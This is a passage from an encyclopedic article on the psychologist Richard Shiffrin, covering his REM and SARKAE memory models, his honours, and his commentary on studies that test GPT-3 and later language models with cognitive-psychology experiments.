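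The earlier lists had a much larger effect than the related words, and Criss and Shiffrin credited Dennis and Humphreys with drawing attention to this factor, which modellers had often left out of their simulations. They then built a version of REM with both kinds of interference. It calculates separate ratios for the word's features and for the context, and combines them so that a trace counts heavily only if both match well. The weight given to each could vary widely without much change in the predictions, so the model shows that the two can work together, but not how much each contributes.

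Criss, Malmberg and Shiffrin (2011) stress that no model rules out interference from past contexts, and that the dispute is about whether it is the only kind. Dennis later moved towards the other side. His 2015 analysis with Adam Osth found that interference from earlier memories dominated. But Fox, Dennis and Osth (2020), in *Accounting for the build-up of proactive interference across lists*, accounted for interference that accumulates from one list to the next, and concluded that other words on the list dominate. This supports REM's basic assumption, though the list-length effect itself is still an unreliable basis for it. *A systematic re-examination of the list-length effect in recognition memory*, a preprint, describes the evidence for the effect as inconsistent and many of the experiments as confounded.

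### How events become knowledge

REM's account of recognition takes for granted that a person who recognises "table" on a list already knows what a table is. Shiffrin and Steyvers suggested in 1997 that this knowledge consists of traces like those of events, but fuller and more accurate. Studying a word leaves a new event trace and also adds information, such as features of the room, to the word's knowledge trace.

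People identify a briefly flashed word more easily if they studied it earlier. In a 2001 model of this kind of priming by Lael Schooler, Shiffrin and Raaijmakers, studying the word adds features of the experimental setting to the person's stored knowledge of it, so that knowledge is a better match when the person sees the word there again. Shiffrin also worked with David Huber on priming by a word shown just before the test word. According to the Rumelhart Prize announcement on Yale University's site, they found that extra study of the first word could reverse its effect. They proposed that people confuse some of the first word's features with those of the test word, and that the system corrects for this by discounting the evidence from those features.

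In his 2007 lecture to the Association for Psychological Science, Shiffrin asked how a system could get started if knowledge shapes events and events build knowledge. He and Angela Nelson proposed an answer called SARKAE (Storing and Retrieving Knowledge and Events). They gave an early account of it in *SARKAE* (2010) and a full one in *The co-evolution of knowledge and event memory* (2013).

In SARKAE, each event leaves its own trace and also adds information to similar traces that it brings to mind. An earlier trace may start as a record of a single event and become a knowledge trace after many similar events, with no sharp line between the two. The spelling and meaning of "table" recur each time, so they become easy to retrieve from the knowledge trace. The details of any one event, such as a particular breakfast, get lost among the others there, though that event's own trace may still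 preserve them.

Knowledge in turn shapes how memory stores events, because most of an event's features come from what the person already knows. Someone who sees a table may store "dinner" as one of its features. Mistakes also depend on knowledge, so memory may store blue as red but not as wet, and it substitutes common features more often than rare ones.

Nelson and Shiffrin wanted to test this on knowledge they could build from scratch, because rare and common words differ in too many other ways, including spelling and meaning. Some researchers even argued that common words are easier to process because they occur in many different contexts, and that frequency itself hardly matters. So Nelson and Shiffrin taught Chinese characters to people who had never studied them.

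In one of their two experiments, seven people did twelve sessions of more than 1,000 trials each. On each trial they saw the same character twice and judged whether its size, angle or contrast had changed. Some characters appeared 3, 9 or 27 times as often as the rarest ones. Every second trial used the same extra character, so the other characters always followed the same one, however often they appeared.

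Afterwards, people were faster and more accurate at saying they had seen a character in training if it had appeared often. The effect was about as large six weeks later. Frequency therefore matters even when context hardly varies.

Participants also studied short lists of characters and tried to recognise them. Soon after training, they made more false alarms to the frequent characters, much as people do with common words. Six weeks later, this effect was no longer significant. Nelson and Shiffrin had explained their other experiment's results by saying that frequent characters resembled each other more in memory because they had often appeared together. That explanation fails here because the characters had not appeared together, and confusion within a list studied minutes earlier should not depend on how long ago the training was. Nelson and Shiffrin therefore gave frequency a role of its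 own in SARKAE. This suggests that REM's rare features are at most part of the reason people recognise rare words better, and Shiffrin and Steyvers had already allowed for other causes.

Some of the evidence is weak. With only seven people tested, the drop in recognition accuracy for frequent characters was not statistically significant, and a programming error ruined a third test. The theory's general idea has lasted better than any particular version of it. In 2026, Cox and Shiffrin still listed how repeated events become knowledge as an open question. Malmberg (2024) concedes in *Introduction*, the first chapter of a book on the 1968 framework and its successors, that even the assumption that each event leaves a separate trace has little evidence behind it. He adopts it because it makes memory simpler to think about.

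### Honours and posts

The National Academy of Sciences elected Shiffrin in 1995, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences in 1996 and the American Philosophical Society in 2005. The Society for Mathematical Psychology's *Richard Shiffrin Wins Lifetime Achievement Award* (2023) attributes these elections to the overall impact of his work.

In 2002 he became the second person to receive the $100,000 David E. Rumelhart Prize, for the formal analysis of human cognition. Rumelhart had earned his doctorate in the same Stanford programme a year before Shiffrin. The prize announcement describes Shiffrin's models as one theory developed over about 35 years. According to the announcement, the 1968 model succeeded most in showing that psychologists could, and should, model control processes.

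The Association for Psychological Science gave him its 2006–2007 William James Fellow Award, which honours a lifetime of contributions to the basic science of psychology. In 2018 he received the Atkinson Prize, another $100,000 award, which his former adviser Richard Atkinson established in 2013. The National Academy of Sciences' *Atkinson Prize in Psychological and Cognitive Sciences* page cites his research on memory, on controlled and automatic attention, and on how knowledge and event memory develop together. Barbara Dosher, who also studies memory and attention, received the other prize that year.

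The Society for Mathematical Psychology gave him its Senior Fellow Award in 2023 for his modelling, mentoring and service to the field. He had chaired the society and the governing board of the Psychonomic Society, an association of experimental psychologists. He had edited the *Journal of Experimental Psychology: Learning, Memory, and Cognition* and directed Indiana's cognitive science programme. Indiana University's *Richard Shiffrin* lists him as Distinguished Professor and Luther Dana Waterman Professor of Psychological and Brain Sciences. He was still publishing from the university in June 2026.

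## Commentary on AI models, 2016 to 2026

Before he wrote about language models, Shiffrin worked on how to find patterns and causes in very large data sets. Correlations in such data are easy to find, but causes are much harder to identify because most of the data do not come from controlled experiments. In 2015 he spoke at a colloquium on the subject. The other speakers included the computer scientists Judea Pearl and Michael Jordan and researchers from Facebook, Google and Microsoft (Durusau, 2015, *Drawing Causal Inference from Big Data*).

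In the abstract of his talk, "The Big Data Sea Change", Shiffrin imagined finding a correlation between two factors in a terabyte of data. One may cause the other, but there might also be "something like 2**300 other potential causal loops". That number is about 2 followed by 90 zeros. Shiffrin called such figures "fanciful and absurd", but thought they showed that the problem needed new techniques. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published his introduction to the colloquium papers in 2016. In 2020 he co-wrote the introduction to another PNAS colloquium, on the brain as a builder of models.

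His 2023 commentary with Melanie Mitchell, also in PNAS, discusses one particular study of GPT-3.

### GPT-3 as a participant

Binz and Schulz (2023), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, treated OpenAI's language model, which had been trained on hundreds of billions of words, as a participant in psychology experiments. Language models were already beating people on most standard benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions researchers use to score AI systems, so the scores were becoming less informative. Psychologists design many experiments to find out how someone solves a problem, which a benchmark score does not show.

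The first set of experiments used 12 vignettes, short written problems from well-known studies. In one, Linda is described as outspoken, bright and politically active, and the reader has to judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is also an active feminist. The second can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but GPT-3 chose it, as people usually do. In another vignette, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, though the tempting answer is 10. GPT-3 gave the tempting answer to this and two similar problems.

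GPT-3 did better on the card problem devised by the psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to pick the cards one must turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on its other side. The answer is A and 7, because only an odd number behind the A or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. GPT-3 answered correctly, whereas most people choose A and 4.

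GPT-3 got six of the 12 vignettes right, and its six mistakes were common human ones. Binz and Schulz described all 12 answers as human-like, but they counted every correct answer as human-like, even on the card problem, which most people get wrong. They did make the test a little harder by adding a third option, neither correct nor tempting to people, to vignettes that had only two.

They also showed that small changes to the vignettes could easily lead GPT-3 to wrong answers. When they listed the cards as 4, 7, A and K, GPT-3 chose A and K. When they wrote that the bat cost $1.00 more than the bat, it still said the ball cost 10 cents. In another vignette, 15% of a city's cabs are blue and 85% are green. When they asked for the probability that a cab in an accident was black, GPT-3 answered 20%.

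### Four tasks it could not have memorised

For the second set of experiments, Binz and Schulz generated the text of each problem with a program, so the same problems could not have been in GPT-3's training data. First they gave it more than 13,000 choices between two gambles. Only the largest of the four versions of GPT-3 did better than chance, and it did slightly worse than people. It showed three of six biases that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had found in people. For example, it chose a certain outcome over a risky one that was worth slightly more on average, and its choices changed when the same gamble was described in terms of losses instead of gains.

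In the second task, GPT-3 chose repeatedly between two options with variable rewards. The experimenters dictated the first four choices, then allowed either one or six free choices. People with six free choices try the less familiar option early, which makes sense because they can use what they learn in later choices. GPT-3 did not do this. Even so, its choices fell short of the best option by an average of 2.72 points, compared with 3.24 for people. A benchmark score would have ranked GPT-3 above people without showing this difference in method.

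The third task was a game about space travel. The player picks planet X or Y and trades with an alien there for treasure. The spaceship reaches the chosen planet 70% of the time and the other planet the rest of the time. Suppose a player sets off for X, lands on Y by accident and finds treasure. A player who just repeats whatever worked last time will choose X again, while one who plans ahead will choose Y, because that is the more likely way back to the treasure. People do some of both, but GPT-3's choices looked like those of a planner. After an accidental landing, it became less likely to repeat its choice if it had found treasure and more likely to repeat it if it had found nothing. When the story was about magic carpets and genies instead, only the effect of finding a reward was statistically significant.

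The last task used three substances in wine casks to test whether GPT-3 could distinguish observing something from causing it. If substance A produces both B and C, finding B in a cask suggests that A is there, and so probably C as well, but adding B oneself gives no evidence about A or C. If instead B produces A, which produces C, then C is equally likely whether one finds B or adds it. Pearl had worked out the mathematics of this distinction, and people follow it fairly well. GPT-3 made the same predictions for both arrangements, so it was evidently not using the causal information in the prompt. Binz and Schulz concluded that its correct predictions for the first arrangement were probably accidental.

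They suggested that GPT-3 was bad at exploring and at causal reasoning because it had learned by passively taking in text, while people learn by asking questions and acting on the world. They also raised the question of whether the method should treat GPT-3 as one participant or many, which is unclear because it is a single model that learned to imitate text by many people.

### The commentary with Mitchell

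In *Probing the psychology of AI models*, Shiffrin and Mitchell (2023) shared others' dissatisfaction with benchmarks. AI systems had matched people on many of them but had rarely performed at a human level more broadly. Many popular benchmarks contain accidental correlations that let a system be "right for the wrong reasons". If the correct answers in a multiple-choice test tended to be the longest, for instance, a system could score well without understanding the questions.

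They welcomed using psychology instead. They wrote that if it could produce a deep understanding of language models, it could bring a "sea change" in how people evaluate AI, and they called the study an "admirable first step". Their main criticism was that the results did not explain why GPT-3 succeeded on some problems and failed on others. They thought this was understandable, since behavioural scientists had spent over a century running such experiments on people and still had a long way to go.

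The criticism is fair for the vignettes but a little too harsh for the other tasks. The experiment with variable rewards showed something about how GPT-3 made its choices, because it ruled out a strategy that people use. But it didn't identify the strategy GPT-3 used, and the explanation about passive learning was proposed after the results and remained untested.

Shiffrin and Mitchell stressed that reordering the cards in a vignette had turned a right answer into a wrong one. They noted that people's answers also depend on context, "but perhaps not in the same ways". This reading seems right, because two systems can agree on 12 standard problems and still solve them differently. Altering the problems is a good way to check whether they do.

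They nevertheless took seriously the possibility that GPT-3 resembles people. People store a vast number of experiences and build knowledge from them, as in the SARKAE model Shiffrin had developed with Angela Nelson, while GPT-3 builds its representation from a vast amount of text. They suggested that both might take advantage of the correlations in what they have encountered.

But they doubted that GPT-3 used explicit reasoning. A person with enough time might imagine turning over each card in the Wason problem and ask what it would reveal, a deliberate strategy of the kind the 1968 chapter called a control process. Explicit reasoning usually involves manipulating information in working memory, and "working memory is not part of GPT-3". They qualified this contrast by noting that people must first retrieve the meaning of a problem's words from long-term memory, so what is in working memory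 may largely reflect what long-term memory contains.

The remark about working memory was too strong even in 2023, at least if working memory includes retaining recent information. In the task with variable rewards, GPT-3 could learn about the options only from the rewards listed earlier in the prompt, and it used them well enough to do better than people. The doubt about explicit reasoning is better supported, because using recent information is not the same as deliberately working through a problem.

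They also repeated a caveat from the study that GPT-3's training data probably included the vignettes. The published studies include people's typical mistakes as well as the correct answers, so GPT-3 could have picked up either from the text. Its human-like mistakes are therefore no better evidence of human-like thinking than its correct answers.

Shiffrin and Mitchell expected language models to have a "substantial impact on all of our lives". They thought the models' surprising abilities might also change how people think about intelligence, which they considered even more profound.

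### Looking for the causes of failure

*Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, a paper that Shiffrin edited for PNAS in 2024, offers part of the explanation that he and Mitchell had found missing. McCoy, Yao and colleagues started from the fact that these models are trained to predict the next word of internet text. They reasoned that such a model should do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood ought to be irrelevant. They tested this and two related predictions on five models and 11 tasks.

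One task used a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Anyone who knows the rule can decode an unlikely sentence as reliably as a likely one, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of likely sentences correctly and only 13% of unlikely ones. When it had to reverse a list of words, its accuracy was 97% if the result was a likely sentence and 53% if it was not. It also did better on common versions of a task than on rare ones that were no harder. For example, it translated English into the most common form of Pig Latin with 42% accuracy and into a rare form with 23%.

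These figures are for models from 2023 and 2024 and are now out of date. Even then, McCoy and colleagues claimed only that unlikely text made a task harder, not that the models were incapable of these tasks. They mostly asked for an answer without any special prompting, and acknowledged that prompting a model to reason step by step could raise its accuracy substantially.

This is a better kind of explanation than the study of GPT-3 provided, because it made predictions that could have failed. It might also explain the card problem, since the order A, K, 4, 7 is familiar from the psychology literature and a rearranged version is presumably rarer. But one changed answer doesn't establish this, because many other explanations would fit it just as well.

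McCoy and colleagues concluded that researchers should not evaluate language models as if they were people. Tests designed for people are good at finding what models and people have in common, but may miss weaknesses that only models have. For example, a psychologist would have little reason to test whether people can decode a cipher only when the message is a likely one. Stella, Hills and Kenett (2023) had similarly called for such work to "extend beyond human biases" in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-like models*, a letter to PNAS. The experiment with gambles had this limitation, since it looked for six biases, all of them human.

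Shiffrin also reviewed *ChatGPT as Research Scientist*, a 2024 PNAS paper by Lehr, Caliskan and colleagues that tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on parts of a scientist's work, such as finding literature and predicting data. Editing or reviewing a paper does not mean agreeing with its conclusions, so neither paper is evidence of his own views.

### Testing newer models

Some of what the 2023 papers reported about GPT-3 soon went out of date. For example, GPT-3 gave tempting but wrong answers to problems like the bat and ball, but *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models but disappeared in ChatGPT* reported that ChatGPT no longer made these errors. This does not settle whether ChatGPT reasoned better, because the paper acknowledges that some models may have seen enough examples in training to answer from memory. Shiffrin and Mitchell's worry about training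 data applies as much to a newer model's correct answers as to GPT-3's mistakes.

Their doubt about explicit reasoning no longer describes current models as well. Many now write out a series of steps before they answer, which lets them keep intermediate results and try alternatives. But *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (2026) notes that it is still unclear why this helps, and that the written steps can differ from the process that produced the answer. A model may therefore write out a sound analysis of the four cards without using it to choose between them, so researchers still have to test whether the written steps explain the choice.

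For modeling a human reader, the problem with language models is now too much memory rather than too little. Oh and Linzen (2026) argue that as language models have become better at predicting the next word, they have become worse at explaining how people read. They attribute this partly to the models' stronger short-term memory and stronger long-term memory of training examples.

*Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (November 2025) repeated an experiment on how people judge probabilities, this time with GPT-5. The researchers matched the instructions as closely as they could, let GPT-5 see its earlier judgments, and asked it to simulate some general characteristics of the human participants. The last step makes the results harder to interpret, because GPT-5's answers may reflect what it has learned about people as well as how it judges probabilities itself.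 Even so, the title describes the human and GPT-5 patterns as divergent.

A model can also do badly for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, which cites Shiffrin and Mitchell on the pitfalls of interpreting such tests, discusses work by Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank showing that the incidental demands of a task can hide a model's abilities. GPT-3's wrong answer to the rearranged cards therefore shows that its performance was fragile, but it is weaker evidence that the model had no grasp of the rule.

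In *Comparability between AI and human cognition and its role in psychological research*, Hsiao (2026) still expects experiments to help reveal the mechanisms behind AI systems' behaviour, alongside computational methods, but she thinks different systems may need different methods. That seems a sensible revision of the original idea, since a standard set of human experiments was unlikely to suit every model.

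### Language models in scientific work

Shiffrin co-wrote *How should the advancement of large language models affect the practice of science?* (Binz, Alaniz et al., 2025), a PNAS article with 18 authors. It presents four positions, each from a different group, and the groups' responses to one another.

Eric Schulz and five colleagues compare language models to knowledgeable research assistants, who can do excellent work but also make mistakes. They think the existing rules of good scientific practice are enough, as long as researchers check what the models produce and say how they used them. They had GPT-4 write the first draft of their contribution from meeting notes.

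Emily Bender, Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West argue that language models capture only patterns in the form of a text, not the information a reader would get from it. They prefer smaller tools built and tested for particular jobs. They also reject using language models in place of human participants, saying that researchers who want to study people "need to work with actual people". This objection does not apply to the experiments on GPT-3, whose purpose was to learn about the model.

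A third group, led by Marco Marelli, emphasises responsible use and openness about what the models contributed. Matthew Botvinick and Samuel Gershman want people to remain responsible for deciding where science should go.

While revising one of their papers, Schulz's group found that they could no longer reproduce their original results, probably because the company that ran the model had changed it. They recommend open models that researchers can run themselves. Without a fixed version, a psychologist who repeats an experiment may unknowingly be testing a different model.

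Shiffrin is not among the contributors to Schulz's position or Bender's, and the article does not present any of the four positions as the view of all its authors. His authorship alone therefore shows that he took part in the debate, but not which position he held.
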